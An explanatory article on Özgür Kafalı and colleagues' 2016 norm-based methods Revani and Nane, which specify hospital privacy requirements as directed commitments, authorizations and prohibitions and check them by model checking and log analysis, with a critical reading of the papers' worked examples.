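# Özgür Kafalı's norm-based methods for privacy requirements: Revani and Nane

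## Privacy rules as relations between accountable parties

Revani and Nane are formal methods for writing privacy and security requirements so that a computer can analyze them. Researchers at North Carolina State University published both in 2016. Each treats a privacy rule as a relation between two parties, one of whom is accountable to the other for following it. The examples come mostly from hospitals and from the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose privacy rules govern what hospitals and their staff may do with patient information.

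Özgür Kafalı is the first author of both papers. According to the University of Kent's *New lecturer joins School of Computing* (2018), he took his doctorate at Boğaziçi University in Turkey, worked at Royal Holloway on an EU project for diabetic patients, and then went to North Carolina as a postdoctoral researcher with funding from the US National Security Agency. He next joined Kent as a lecturer and was still there in December 2019, when a longer successor to Revani appeared.

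*Revani* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2016) presents the first method and appeared in the September/October issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Its name abbreviates "Revision and Verification of Normative Specifications". Nirav Ajmeri was then a doctoral student, and Munindar Singh was a professor who co-directed the university's security research laboratory. *NANE* (Kafalı, Singh and Williams, 2016) presents the second method and appeared the same September at a conference in Beijing on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering for working out what a system must do for the people with a stake in it. Its title comes from Turkish slang for shenanigans. Laurie Williams, a colleague in the same department, did not work on Revani.

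### What access control leaves out

Hospital software usually protects records by role-based access control, which determines the records each user can open by the user's role. The Nane paper begins with a case that this control does not prevent. Alice, a physician, and Don, a nurse, are reading a patient's electronic health record (EHR) on Alice's computer. Alice is called out of the room and leaves her session open. Don knows that Alice is treating one of his neighbours, so he uses her session to look up the neighbour's record. Although the software has worked correctly, Kafalı and colleagues call this misuse, which they define as harm by someone acting within the technical controls, whether by accident or on purpose. They also cite a real breach in which someone failed to wipe the hard drives of photocopiers, exposing 350,000 patient files. The US Department of Health and Human Services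 imposed a $1.2 million fine.

They also argue that technical means cannot prevent misuse at all. That is too strong for their own example, since a screen that locked after a minute would probably have stopped Don. The Revani paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that a short timeout interrupts a physician's work and that people get round it, for instance by storing the password in the browser, where someone else can steal it.

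Once a physician has properly opened a record, no access rule can stop her from disclosing what she read. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge in *Revani* that newer access-control languages already let policies waive patient consent in a disaster. But suppose that a hospital, short of staff after an earthquake, gives temporary logins to physicians from elsewhere. Access control can record that they may open the files, but it cannot express their obligations to anyone afterwards.

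### Three kinds of norm

Both methods therefore describe the hospital as a sociotechnical system, meaning people and organisations together with the software they use to deal with each other. The software side consists of mechanisms, which are controls that make an action possible or impossible, such as a password check. The social side consists of norms, which are conditional relations written N(subject, object, antecedent, consequent). The subject is the party the norm applies to, and the object is the other party. The antecedent is the condition that puts the norm in force, and the consequent is what the norm then requires, permits or forbids.

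N stands for one of three types. The examples below are from *Revani*, where PHY is the physician, HOS is the hospital, PHI is protected health information (the patient data that HIPAA covers), and ¬ means "not".

| Type | Example | Meaning | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | C(PHY, HOS, EHR, ¬LOGGED_IN) | After reading a patient's record, the physician must log out | Physician |
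| Authorization | A(PHY, HOS, EMERGENCY, EHR) | In an emergency, the physician may read a patient's record | Hospital |
| Prohibition | P(PHY, HOS, true, PHI_DISCLOSED) | The physician must never disclose a patient's information | Physician |

*Desen*, the 2019 successor by Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, gives the clearest account of how a norm changes over time. For example, the physician's commitment to log out is conditional before she opens a record. If the chance to open one passes, the commitment expires and nobody has done anything wrong. If she does open one, the commitment becomes "detached", meaning that it is in force. Logging out then satisfies the commitment, and it is violated once logging out in time has become impossible.

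The words "in time" are needed because a physician who stays logged in all afternoon may still log out at five. In *Nane*, Kafalı and colleagues therefore attach deadlines to all three types. With a one-hour limit, a physician who opens a record at 1.45 p.m. and logs out at 5 p.m. violates the norm.

A prohibition reverses the last step, so disclosure violates it and reaching the end of the period without disclosure satisfies it. The prohibition in the table has "true" as its antecedent, so it is in force from the start and cannot expire.

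An authorization moves through the same states as a commitment, but the object, the party that grants it, is accountable for a violation. Kafalı and colleagues explain in *Desen* that an authorization acts as a commitment on that party. Suppose that the hospital declares an emergency and its login system still refuses the physician. The authorization is violated because it was detached and the physician could not read the record. She is not at fault, since she had permission to read it but no duty to do so. The hospital is accountable because it granted the permission and runs the software.

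Under the formal rules in *Nane*, a detached authorization is violated when its consequent never occurs. Taken literally, this would put the hospital at fault if a physician saw no need to open the record during the emergency. The formal states reflect only whether she opened it, although the explanation in *Desen* uses the sensible test of whether she could have.

### What changes when people can disobey

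In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave requirements engineering its standard formula:

Assumptions, Mechanisms ⊢ Requirements

The symbol ⊢ means "entail". The engineer has to find mechanisms such that any software built to them will meet the requirements, provided that the assumptions about the surrounding world hold. Kafalı and colleagues add one term in *Revani*:

Assumptions, Mechanisms, Norms ⊢ Requirements

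The left-hand side is now the specification, and part of it is rules that people can break. Under the old formula, Zave and Jackson's, a designer could meet the requirement that a logout follow every reading of a record by building an automatic logout or by assuming that physicians log out. The formula does not forbid norms, as *Desen* concedes, but they can only go among the assumptions. If such an assumption turns out to be false, the proof no longer holds, and the specification does not identify anyone who should have acted differently.

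With the commitment C(PHY, HOS, EHR, ¬LOGGED_IN) in the specification, the requirement follows for every enactment (every possible history of the system) in which the physician keeps her commitment. This adds little logically, since the commitment nearly restates the requirement, but it lets a designer suppose that the physician breaks the norm and see which requirements then fail. The new formula gives a weaker guarantee than the old one, because it requires people to follow the norms in addition to correct software in the expected surroundings.

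The earlier *Protos* (2014), which Singh wrote with Chopra, Dalpiaz and others, puts the condition into the formula itself, as a separate term E for the assumption that all parties keep their commitments. The paper notes that assuming E at the design stage does not oblige anyone to comply later. *Revani* states the same condition in the prose around its formula. According to the paper, *Revani* adds to *Protos* a treatment of norms other than commitments, a formal description of mechanisms, and automatic verification.

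*Protos* also gives an example of the choice between preventing an act with software and regulating it with a norm. An insurer wants to approve any replacement part above $500 that a car mechanic orders. One solution, which the literature calls regimentation, is software that blocks the order until someone records the approval. This ensures approval, but a mechanic with an urgent job can't order the part if the person who approves orders is on holiday. The other is a commitment by the mechanic to the insurer to get approval first. She can then still order the part without waiting for approval, at the risk that the insurer will refuse to pay.

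Hospitals can enforce some privacy rules through software or state them as norms. For example, software can refuse to open a record without the patient's consent. But the rule against passing on what one has read can exist only as a norm.

### Singh's ocean instruments

The directed norm comes from Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013), which discusses the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project through which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share underwater gliders, buoys and data. The participants own most of the equipment, and none has authority over the others. A researcher who lends out a sensor can forbid the borrower to change its firmware, but no central software can enforce this once the borrower has the sensor. Singh therefore treats each rule as running from one named participant to another, which makes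 clear who must follow the rule and who has grounds to complain if it is broken.

Singh's model was richer than the one in the 2016 papers. Every norm had a fifth element, the organisation within which it arose, and that organisation could hear complaints. The model also had two more types of norm, sanctions and powers. A sanction specifies what the object may do to the subject, such as give a poor rating or expel a member, in response to some act. A power is the ability to change other people's norms, as when an administrator admits a new member by creating an account. Singh held that every prohibition on conduct outside the software's control needs a sanction, because the software cannot block the act.

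In one of his scenarios, a user from a Monterey laboratory misuses an instrument owned by a member of a Chesapeake laboratory. The owner complains to the Chesapeake laboratory, and the complaint reaches Monterey through a joint body. Monterey must then consider punishing its user or risk being expelled from the partnership. The 2016 methods kept the idea that a norm makes one party accountable to another, but left out this process for handling complaints and sanctions.

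The definition of a violated authorization also changed. Under the 2013 definition, a colleague permitted to use an instrument between seven and nine in the evening violated the authorization by using it at ten, and was at fault. In the 2016 papers, the grantor is at fault, because an authorization is violated when the permitted act fails to come about. A designer who wants to forbid use at ten now has to write a separate prohibition. The newer definition has the advantage of making a permission worth something to its holder, though Singh had already listed an authorization as a liability for the party that grants it.

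### Norms in contextual integrity

Researchers had modeled privacy as norms before Revani. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits its setting. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed parts of the theory in logic. Their norms cover whom the information is about, how it travels, and what happened before or must happen after. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, illustrate the idea with a patient who tells a doctor about his health. Confidentiality governs that flow. If he tells a friend instead, the governing principle may be reciprocity, because friends, unlike doctors and patients, expect to hear about each other's troubles.

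A norm of this kind describes a proper flow of information, while Revani and Nane use norms to state which party is accountable to which. The two kinds of norm are compatible, and a designer might well want both.

*Revani* objects more sharply that earlier norm-based work either concentrates on control software or treats norms as hard constraints, meaning rules that nobody in the model ever breaks. *Desen* directs this criticism at Barth and colleagues, saying that they assume agents always comply. The framework of Shvartzshnaider and colleagues also closely fits the description of treating norms as hard constraints. It collects users' judgments about which flows are acceptable, turns them into logical rules, and blocks any flow that breaks a rule while the system is running.

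However, the objection goes too far when applied to the whole school. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues themselves list earlier work in the tradition on detecting infractions and on accountability. Anupam Datta, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, also led a project at Carnegie Mellon on privacy audits in health care. The project's summary, SHARPS's *Audit*, starts from the position that catching and punishing those who break privacy law costs money, so the project evidently did not expect everyone to comply. It also takes up a matter that the directed norm leaves open.

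### What recourse the patient has

A norm can name an accountable party, but holding that party to account also requires someone to notice a violation and someone able to act on it. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2019) point out that nothing enforces norms directly, so they work only as far as people and their software know of them and act on them. Nane searches logs for violations, but a physician who discusses a patient over dinner leaves no log entry. The notation N(subject, object, antecedent, consequent) also has no place for a sanction. Other computer scientists have defined accountability to include enforcement. A formal definition that Rebecca Wright co-wrote covers both automatic enforcement and enforcement through an authority.

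In all three examples in the table, the physician is accountable to the hospital. The patient appears only inside the propositions, as the person whose record somebody opens or discloses. Kafalı and colleagues saw this problem. In *Revani* they imagine a hospital that prohibits its staff from discussing other patients with visiting physicians, and they ask, "what recourse do patients have when the prohibition is violated?" They answer that such questions call for a framework that joins the technical and the social. Their framework joins the two, but the norms they write give the patient no claim on anyone.

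Some examples in *Nane* involve parties outside the hospital. A hospital authorises parents to see their child's record, and so is accountable to them if it blocks their access. An organisation covered by HIPAA commits to handing over information when the Department of Health and Human Services investigates. But *Nane* represents HIPAA's central rule, that a covered organisation may not disclose a patient's information without written permission, as a prohibition with the hospital as its object. Since hospitals are themselves covered organisations, a hospital that leaked a record would be accountable to itself. Singh's 2013 model rules this out by requiring the two parties to be distinct.

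The definition of a norm does not require this choice. P(PHYSICIAN, PATIENT, true, PHI_DISCLOSED) is a well-formed prohibition that makes the physician accountable to the patient. Giving the patient recourse would require a second norm that commits the hospital to compensate the patient if the physician violates the first. Singh wrote a norm of this form in 2013, with the violation of one commitment as the antecedent of another. But the grammar in *Nane* builds antecedents only from propositions about the world, so an antecedent cannot refer to the state of another norm.

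## Revani: checking and revising a set of norms

Revani checks whether a specification meets each requirement in a list. The specification lists the roles (here the physician and the hospital), the propositions, and the actions and events that make those propositions true or false, followed by the assumptions, mechanisms and norms. When the specification doesn't meet a requirement, Revani's revision tool suggests changes.

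The assumption ¬LOGGED_IN ← POWER_FAILURE means that nobody can be logged in during a power failure. A mechanism has the form M(enabler, add, delete). While the enabler is true, the mechanism can make the propositions in the add set true and those in the delete set false. Logging in is M(PASSWORD, {LOGGED_IN}, {}), so a correct password can make LOGGED_IN true and makes no propositions false.

### A tree of possible histories

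Revani states requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), which treats the possible futures of a system as a tree. The root is the starting state, and the tree branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each path from the root is one enactment. In *Desen*, Kafalı and colleagues describe a procedure for building the tree. It starts with the propositions that are always true, applies each mechanism whose enabler holds, and records the resulting state. It then does the same from every new state until no more appear. Only one party acts at a time.

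A basic CTL formula has two letters in front of a proposition. The first is A for "on all branches from here" or E for "on at least one branch from here". The second is G for "at every point on the branch" or F for "at some point on the branch". AF p means p will eventually come true whatever happens, and EF p means p could come true. The hospital example has four requirements, in which the arrow means "if … then".

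| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R-Disclose | AG(¬PHI_DISCLOSED) | Nobody ever discloses the patient's information, in any history |
| R-Access | EF(EHR) | In at least one history, a physician opens the record |
| R-Logout | AG(EHR → AF ¬LOGGED_IN) | Whenever a physician opens a record, she later logs out, whatever else happens |
| R-Share | AG(DISASTER → EF PHI_SHARED) | At any point in a disaster, a physician could still go on to share the patient's information with the family |

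R-Access and R-Share use E because a physician must be able to do these things but need not do them. In the talk slides *A Sociotechnical Systems Perspective on the Science of Security and Privacy*, Singh writes R-Access with AF, which would wrongly require a physician to open the record in every history, including one in which she logs in and immediately logs out.

R-Logout has no deadline, so even a very late logout meets it.

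### Checking R-Logout

Kafalı and colleagues illustrate the check on a tree of eight states, S0 to S7. The physician starts at S0 and logs in, reaching S1. She may log out without reading anything, ending at S3. Otherwise she opens a patient's record and reaches S2. From there she may log out at once or do other work first (S4), and the branches on which she logs out end at S5 and S6. On the last branch she keeps working and never logs out, which leads to S7.

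R-Logout holds on the branch to S3 because she never opened a record. It holds on the branches to S5 and S6 because she logged out after opening one. It fails on the branch to S7, so the whole model fails, because the formula must hold on every branch.

On a realistic tree, a model checker does this by exploring the states and either confirming a formula or producing a counterexample. Revani uses an existing model checker, NuSMV, in two ways. In the first, the designer assumes that everyone complies. Adding the commitment C(PHY, HOS, EHR, ¬LOGGED_IN) removes every history in which the physician breaks it, so S7 disappears and R-Logout holds. The designer thus learns which norms a requirement needs.

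In the second, the designer leaves the violations in. NuSMV then produces a counterexample in which the physician never keeps the commitment, and the designer can see which requirements depend on the physician keeping it.

The second use can reveal only harm that the designer has put into the model. If the physician and the hospital are the only roles, a forgotten logout breaks only R-Logout. The real danger is that someone will misuse the open session, as the nurse Don did when he used Alice's to read his neighbour's record. To reveal that danger, the designer would have to add a nurse and a mechanism that lets him read records in a session someone else has opened.

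### Stronger and weaker norms

To revise norms in a controlled way, Revani compares norms of the same type between the same two parties. The stronger norm is in force whenever the weaker one is, and perhaps at other times too. Formally, the weaker norm's antecedent entails the stronger norm's.

The test for the consequent depends on the type of norm. A stronger commitment requires at least as much as a weaker one, so its consequent entails the weaker one's. A stronger authorization permits at least as much, and a stronger prohibition forbids at least as much, so for these two types the weaker norm's consequent entails the stronger one's. In the examples below, the physician is the subject, the hospital is the object, ∨ means "or", and ∧ means "and".

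| Type | Stronger norm (antecedent, consequent) | Weaker norm (antecedent, consequent) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | CONSENT ∨ EMERGENCY, EHR ∨ ASK_PARENTS | CONSENT, EHR |
| Commitment | true, OPERATION ∧ CLINIC | EMERGENCY, OPERATION |
| Prohibition | true, PHI_SHARED ∨ PHI_DISCLOSED | ¬EPIDEMIC, PHI_DISCLOSED |

The stronger commitment, for instance, obliges the physician to operate and to do clinic duty at all times, while the weaker one obliges her only to operate, and only in an emergency. A stronger authorization, however, gives the physician more freedom, which may well be worse for privacy.

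The revision patterns are templates built on this comparison, and three of them give people more freedom to act. *Expansion* strengthens an authorization. For example, a physician who could read a child's record may now also talk to the parents. *Release of liability* weakens a commitment, so a physician who owed the hospital both operations and clinic duty now owes it only operations. *Accessibility* weakens a prohibition, so a physician who could neither share a patient's information with colleagues nor publish it online may now share it with colleagues.

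Relaxing a norm can also create more ways to do harm, so two patterns combine a relaxation with a new norm. *Responsibility* strengthens an authorization and adds a commitment that takes effect when someone uses the permission. For example, if a hospital allows longer sessions, the physician can commit to logging out when she finishes. *Limitation* weakens a prohibition and adds another, possibly on someone else. For example, once physicians may share information with colleagues, the hospital can forbid those colleagues to publish it.

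The formal definition of limitation does not fit that example. It makes the act that the weakened prohibition still forbids the antecedent of the new prohibition. Here that act is publishing online, so the new prohibition would apply to the colleague only after the physician had published. The definition works when the weakened prohibition covers the same act in fewer situations, such as when it forbids sharing the information except in emergencies. The new prohibition then takes effect as soon as anyone shares the information.

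The last pattern, *enabler*, changes the software by loosening the condition on a mechanism. After the change, a system that opened a record only with the patient's consent might also open it in an emergency.

### The disaster scenario

Kafalı and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a hospital that has to cope with a national disaster. The initial specification reflects common practice in emergency medicine before the HIPAA privacy rule was revised in 2003. Singh gives its norms in his slides:

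- A(PHY, HOS, CONSENT, EHR)
- P(PHY, HOS, true, PHI_SHARED)
- P(PHY, HOS, true, PHI_DISCLOSED)

This specification meets only R-Disclose. R-Share fails because the physician is not allowed to share information even in a disaster, and R-Logout fails because no norm covers the use of computers. According to Kafalı and colleagues, R-Access fails because the physician needs the patient's consent.

That last verdict does not seem to follow from the formula. EF(EHR) requires only one history in which a physician opens the record, and a mechanism in the specification lets the patient consent at any time. A history in which the patient consents and the physician then reads the record should therefore satisfy the formula. The intended requirement was presumably access *without* consent, but the formula does not include that condition. *Desen* includes it in its version of R-Share, which requires a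 history in which a physician tells the family during an emergency and without consent.

The first revision expands the authorization to A(PHY, HOS, CONSENT ∨ LOGGED_IN, EHR), so a physician who has logged in to the emergency department's computer may read the record without consent. This repairs R-Access. But a login now replaces consent on ordinary days too, and an unattended session exposes records to anyone who sits down at the computer. Elsewhere in his slides, Singh lists a prohibition on opening other patients' records, which would reduce the first risk but is not among the norms of this scenario.

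Next, the responsibility pattern repairs R-Logout by adding C(PHY, HOS, EHR, ¬LOGGED_IN), the physician's commitment to log out. The hospital now depends on the physician remembering to do so.

The third revision, an accessibility pattern, removes the prohibition on sharing and keeps the one on disclosing information to outsiders. R-Share now holds, as do the other three requirements. The new risk is that the physician may share information on any day, although R-Share concerned only disasters, and that no norm binds the people she tells.

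A narrower change, to P(PHY, HOS, ¬DISASTER, PHI_SHARED), would have been enough. This prohibition is weaker than the original, so the accessibility pattern allows it, and it would keep the ban when there is no disaster. Kafalı and colleagues word the corresponding prohibition in *Desen* this way. The Revani tool computes several alternatives, but the paper shows only one, and none of the four requirements is a reason to prefer the narrower version.

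The law is closer to the narrower version. After floods in Kerr County, Texas, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) waived the penalties for hospitals that spoke to a patient's family without the patient's agreement. Under HHS's general rules, such a waiver lasts at most 72 hours after a hospital activates its disaster protocol, and it ends earlier if the official declaration does. The waiver lifts only the penalty and leaves the privacy rule in place. Revani cannot express this because its norms carry no sanctions.

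### Sound but not complete

Kafalı and colleagues describe the revision process as sound, meaning that whenever the tool suggests a revision for a requirement, the revised specification meets that requirement. They add that the process is not complete, so the tool may fail to find a revision even when one exists.

One reason is that each pattern starts from an existing norm or mechanism and relaxes it, sometimes adding a new norm. If a specification had no norms, the tool could not add a prohibition on disclosure, although that single norm would meet R-Disclose. The search is also hard in general. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) treats the related problem of finding or revising norms so that they classify a set of recorded histories without error. It proves both tasks NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

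Soundness also covers only the requirements that someone has written down. The disaster scenario shows that a revision can meet all of them and still give up more privacy than necessary. Stakeholders must state their requirements explicitly and make sure that these do not contradict each other, since Revani does not check. The evidence that the process works in practice is this one scenario, with two roles and a handful of norms.

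### Moving a rule between software and people

Revani's patterns change either a norm or a mechanism. *Desen* adds two patterns that convert between them. *Normify* loosens a software control and has a person commit to doing what the software did before. In the paper's example, a hospital computer logs a physician out after 15 minutes of inactivity. After the revision, it waits 120 minutes, and the physician commits to logging out when she leaves the computer unattended. The longer wait gives staff less reason to bypass the control.

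If the physician forgets, her session can now stay open an hour and three-quarters longer. Desen pairs the new commitment with an assumption that she is trustworthy, which in this model means she keeps her commitments and obeys her prohibitions. A designer who wants to know the consequences of a lapse has to remove that assumption.

*Mechanize* does the reverse. Physicians who had committed to clearing the browser's cache after using a public computer get a plugin that clears it automatically, and are prohibited from removing the plugin. Other additions let a designer strengthen norms, create one from scratch (which fills the gap described above), or appoint an overseer who commits to making sure someone else keeps a norm. Kafalı and colleagues say the collection is not exhaustive.

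*Desen* offers designers two rules of thumb for choosing between norms and software: a mechanism costs more to implement than a norm costs to enforce, but a broken norm is a greater risk than a malfunctioning mechanism. The paper then revises a larger version of the disaster scenario in both ways.

The norm-based solution splits one broad prohibition into three, so that physicians may inform outside physicians and the family without consent in an emergency. This meets R-Share but breaks R-Disclose, because the outside physicians could pass the information on. Adding a prohibition on the outside physicians fixes this.

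The software-based solution replaces the broad prohibition with a plugin that stops physicians from copying or downloading a record for sharing unless the patient has consented. As written, the plugin also applies during emergencies, when, under the model's assumptions, patients cannot consent. It therefore seems to block the sharing that R-Share is meant to allow.

Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *Kont*, compare whole specifications by liveness, roughly how much good they enable, and safety, how much harm they prevent. Because people can disobey, *Kont* weakens the usual definitions. Liveness requires that the good thing happens, and safety that the bad thing does not, unless someone is held to account. *Kont* compares a strict hospital with one that lets outside physicians help, counting how many of 48 possible surgical procedures each supports. On ordinary days each supports nine.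 In an emergency the strict hospital supports five and the flexible one 35, but the flexible hospital's safety score falls from 1.00 to 0.14 because the score counts every procedure by an outside physician as unsafe. During a server failure the strict hospital supports no procedures but still scores a perfect 1.00 for safety. The scores show the trade-off, but a hospital could hardly use them to choose a policy.

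In a later framework, *A Normative Approach for Resilient Multiagent Systems*, Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues replace the yes-or-no check with the probability that a system will recover in time after a requirement fails. Their example is two factories that must bring pollution back down after it passes a limit. Adding commitments to reduce pollution, along with the actions needed to fulfil them, raised the minimum probability of meeting the recovery requirement over seven time steps from 0.43 to 0.89. The designer still has to decide which change to try.

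## Nane: deriving misuse cases and searching logs for them

In Nane's opening case, the nurse Don reads his neighbour's record through Alice's open session. The hospital prohibits both of them from reading the records of patients they are not treating, so Don has broken a prohibition, and Alice has broken a commitment to end her session. Revani's model checking could show a designer which requirements depend on those two norms. Nane derives the sequences of events that would break a norm, then searches a hospital's logs for misuse.

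Kafalı and colleagues describe logging as the established way for software to support accountability, but they find that current logs may lack events needed to judge whether someone misused the system. Logs may also hold events that nobody needs, which adds to the harm if a log leaks. A set of norms can guide the choice of which events to log, since each norm refers to the events that determine whether someone has broken it.

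### Events, facts and deadlines

Nane expresses norms in the Event Calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* describes it as a way of inferring what is true at each moment from which events happened, when they happened, and what each kind of event does. A fact that can change over time is called a "fluent". For example, a login starts the fluent "Bob is logged in" and a logout ends it. The fluent stays true in between without anyone restating it.

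The calculus also assumes by default that only the listed events happened. This is a strong assumption for a hospital log. If a patient signs a consent form on paper and nobody enters it, Nane will treat the patient as not having consented.

The state of a norm is a fluent, and each norm has two time windows, one for the antecedent and one for the consequent. Suppose a patient may withdraw consent up to hour 24, and if the patient does, a physician must not open the record until hour 48. If the patient withdraws consent at hour 10, the prohibition becomes detached. Opening the record at hour 20 then violates it. If the physician has not opened the record by hour 48, the prohibition is satisfied. If the patient has not withdrawn consent by hour 24, the prohibition expires.

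### From a norm to a list of misuse cases

An analyst first writes the norms by hand, turning each "must" in the requirements into a commitment, each "must not" into a prohibition, and each "may" into an authorization. This is easy to get wrong. The paper's formula for HIPAA's disclosure rule has "consent" as the antecedent instead of "no consent", so it forbids a hospital to disclose information exactly when the patient has agreed.

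Nane then collects the propositions in a norm and generates every order in which some or all of them could come true. It discards impossible orders, such as a patient's visit before the patient's admission. For P(PHYSICIAN, HOSPITAL, ¬consent, access_EHR), which forbids opening a record without consent, there are five enactments:

| Enactment | Outcome under the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Complies |
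| The patient consents | Complies |
| The physician opens the record | Violates |
| The patient consents, then the physician opens the record | Complies |
| The physician opens the record, then the patient consents | Violates |

Next, Nane marks the enactments that do not comply as potential misuses. The formal test is stricter than the table, because it counts an enactment as compliant only if the norm ends up satisfied. A physician who never opens a record leaves her commitment to log out either conditional or expired. Taken literally, the algorithm would list a day on which she did nothing as a potential misuse. An earlier abstract of the paper, in the online research archive CPS-VO, called the process "sound and complete with respect to the stated norms", but the published abstract omits that claim.

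The number of enactments grows very quickly with the number of propositions. There are n!/(n−k)! ways to put k of n propositions in order, and the total is the sum of these for every k from 0 to n. Two propositions give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 enactments, three give 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16, four give 65, six give 1,957, and ten would give nearly ten million.

For this reason, Nane treats one norm at a time. Two norms with three different propositions each give 32 enactments if Nane handles them separately, but 1,957 if it combines them. Handling them separately misses harm that occurs only when two norms are broken. Don could read the record only because Alice had not logged out, and no list made from a single norm contains that sequence. The lists also leave out repetition, since each proposition appears at most once in an enactment. For example, the five cases above do not include a physician who opens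 a record, obtains consent and opens it again.

Finally, the analyst reviews the results and refines the norms. In the paper's example, the prohibition already has an exception for emergencies, and the analyst adds that physicians normally open a record in connection with a visit:

- Before: P(PHYSICIAN, HOSPITAL, ¬consent ∧ ¬emergency, access_EHR)
- After: P(PHYSICIAN, HOSPITAL, (¬consent ∨ ¬visit) ∧ ¬emergency, access_EHR)

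The new prohibition is in force more often, so it is stronger in Revani's terms. Opening a record with consent but without a visit is now a potential misuse. The extra proposition raises the number of enactments from 16 to 65, before Nane removes the impossible ones.

The refined norm prohibits physicians from reading a patient's record before a visit, which is too strict because they often do so shortly beforehand to prepare. The prohibition depends only on the order of events, so it can't distinguish reading the record an hour early from reading it a month early.

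### Rules about time

Nane therefore adds "conformance rules", which describe when an event is normal. The paper has four:

- A visit is conformant between 9 and 17, the office hours.
- Opening a record is conformant less than two hours before or after a conformant visit by the same patient to the same physician.
- A logout is conformant less than one hour after the physician opened a record. The rule also has a condition about the physician being inactive, which the paper does not define.
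- A login is always conformant.

Nane reports an event as a misuse if it violates a norm or if no rule makes it conformant. Because of the second test, the analyst has to write a rule for every type of acceptable event, or Nane will report events of that type as misuse.

### Dr Bob's 72 hours

Kafalı and colleagues demonstrate the search on an invented log of one physician, Dr Bob, from Monday to Wednesday. They report three misuses: Bob opens John's record before John has consented, opens Kate's record without her consent, and logs out four hours after opening it.

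Applying the printed rules by hand gives a longer list. The last column below shows the result of comparing each logout with the record Bob opened before it, assuming the undefined inactivity condition is met.

| Hour | Event | Reported in the paper | Result of the printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Bob logs in | No | Conformant |
| 9 | Bob opens John's record | Yes | Misuse: no conformant visit |
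| 10 | Bob logs out | No | Misuse: one hour is not less than one hour |
| 16 | John gives consent | No | Misuse: no rule covers consent |
| 32 | Bob logs in | No | Conformant |
| 33 | Bob opens John's record | No | Misuse: the visit at 34 is not conformant |
| 34 | John visits Bob | No | Misuse: 34 is not between 9 and 17 |
| 35 | Bob logs out | No | Misuse: two hours after opening the record |
| 56 | Bob logs in | No | Conformant |
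| 60 | Bob opens Kate's record | Yes | Misuse: no visit |
| 64 | Bob logs out | Yes | Misuse: four hours after opening the record |

The rules flag eight of the eleven events, all except the logins. Two of the faults are easy to fix. Converting hour 34 to 10 a.m. makes John's visit and Bob's preparation for it conformant. Adding a rule that giving consent is always conformant removes another false alarm.

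Changing the limit to "at most one hour" would clear Monday's logout but not Tuesday's, which comes two hours after Bob opened the record. However, the printed rule does not require him to open the record *before* he logs out. Monday's logout at hour 10 could therefore match the record he opened on Tuesday at hour 33, because 10 − 33 = −23, which is less than one. Tuesday's logout could match Wednesday's record in the same way. Wednesday's logout has no later record to match, so it would still fail. If the inactivity condition allows such backward matches, the two repairs give exactly the three published misuses. This may explain the published list, but the paper does not include enough of the program to tell.

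The reasons also differ. According to Kafalı and colleagues, opening John's record on Monday and Kate's on Wednesday violated the prohibition on opening records without consent. Under the printed rules, however, a prohibition comes into force, or becomes "detached", only when an event makes its antecedent true. The antecedent here is the absence of consent, which was already true on Monday morning and is not brought about by any event in the log. The prohibition therefore never comes into force, and the rules flag both events only because there was no visit nearby.

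These are mostly slips in a short example, and a programmer could correct them, but a harder problem would remain in live use. A monitor running at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, an hour before John's visit, would report Bob for opening the record, then withdraw the report once the visit appeared in the log. It would do the same for every physician who opened a record to prepare for an appointment.

The monitor also checks only a fixed window of time, here the past 72 hours. John's consent drops out of that window on Thursday afternoon. Unless someone then entered it again as a starting fact, a working consent rule would flag Bob's next look at the record as a violation.

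### Running Nane on Alice and Don

Suppose Alice opens her patient's record at 1 p.m., Don opens his neighbour's in her session at 1.30, and Alice comes back and logs out at 2.15. Both record openings are logged under Alice's name, and Don's name does not appear in the log.

Alice is treating the neighbour, so the neighbour has probably consented to her reading the record, in which case the log shows no violation of the consent rule. If the neighbour also had an appointment with Alice at about that time, the second opening conforms too. Without an appointment, Nane would report it, but as a misuse by Alice.

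Her late logout is the better clue. She logs out 75 minutes after opening her own patient's record, which breaks the one-hour limit. But the logout rule counts any record opened under her name, and Don opened one 45 minutes before she logged out, so his misuse of the session makes her logout look normal.

Better records of user names would not solve this. *Measuring the Forensic-Ability of Audit Logs for Nonrepudiation* (2013) includes a unique user identifier among the data a log needs to prevent users from denying their actions. But this identifies the account, and the person using it may not be its owner. Hospital staff also share accounts deliberately. In the interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most people denied sharing login details with colleagues, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened.

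A report naming Alice would still have some value. She left the session open, and Kafalı and colleagues hold that she should be accountable for that. An investigator who questioned her might find out about Don.

Nane's conformance rule tests logouts, so it doesn't apply if Alice never logs out. A violated commitment could still count as misuse, but in the monitoring example the commitment to log out has no deadline, so Alice never violates it by waiting.

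Elsewhere the paper gives the same commitment a one-hour deadline. Missing it would be a failure to act, as the photocopier breach was. The paper prints detailed rules only for prohibitions and calls the rules for other norms analogous. By analogy, the commitment would be violated at the first event after the deadline, since only events change facts in the Event Calculus. Nane would then report that event as the misuse, even if it was a colleague logging in on another ward. If the log contained no events after the deadline, Nane would report nothing.

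### How Custard handles events that never happen

*Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016), a language published a few months before Nane, deals with missing events directly. It computes the states of norms from events stored in a database. The designer describes each norm in a few lines, and a compiler turns these into queries in SQL, the standard database language. In one example, a company that stores health data authorises a third party to fetch a patient's data between one and ten days after asking for it. The norm takes four lines, while the query that finds the completed cases takes dozens.

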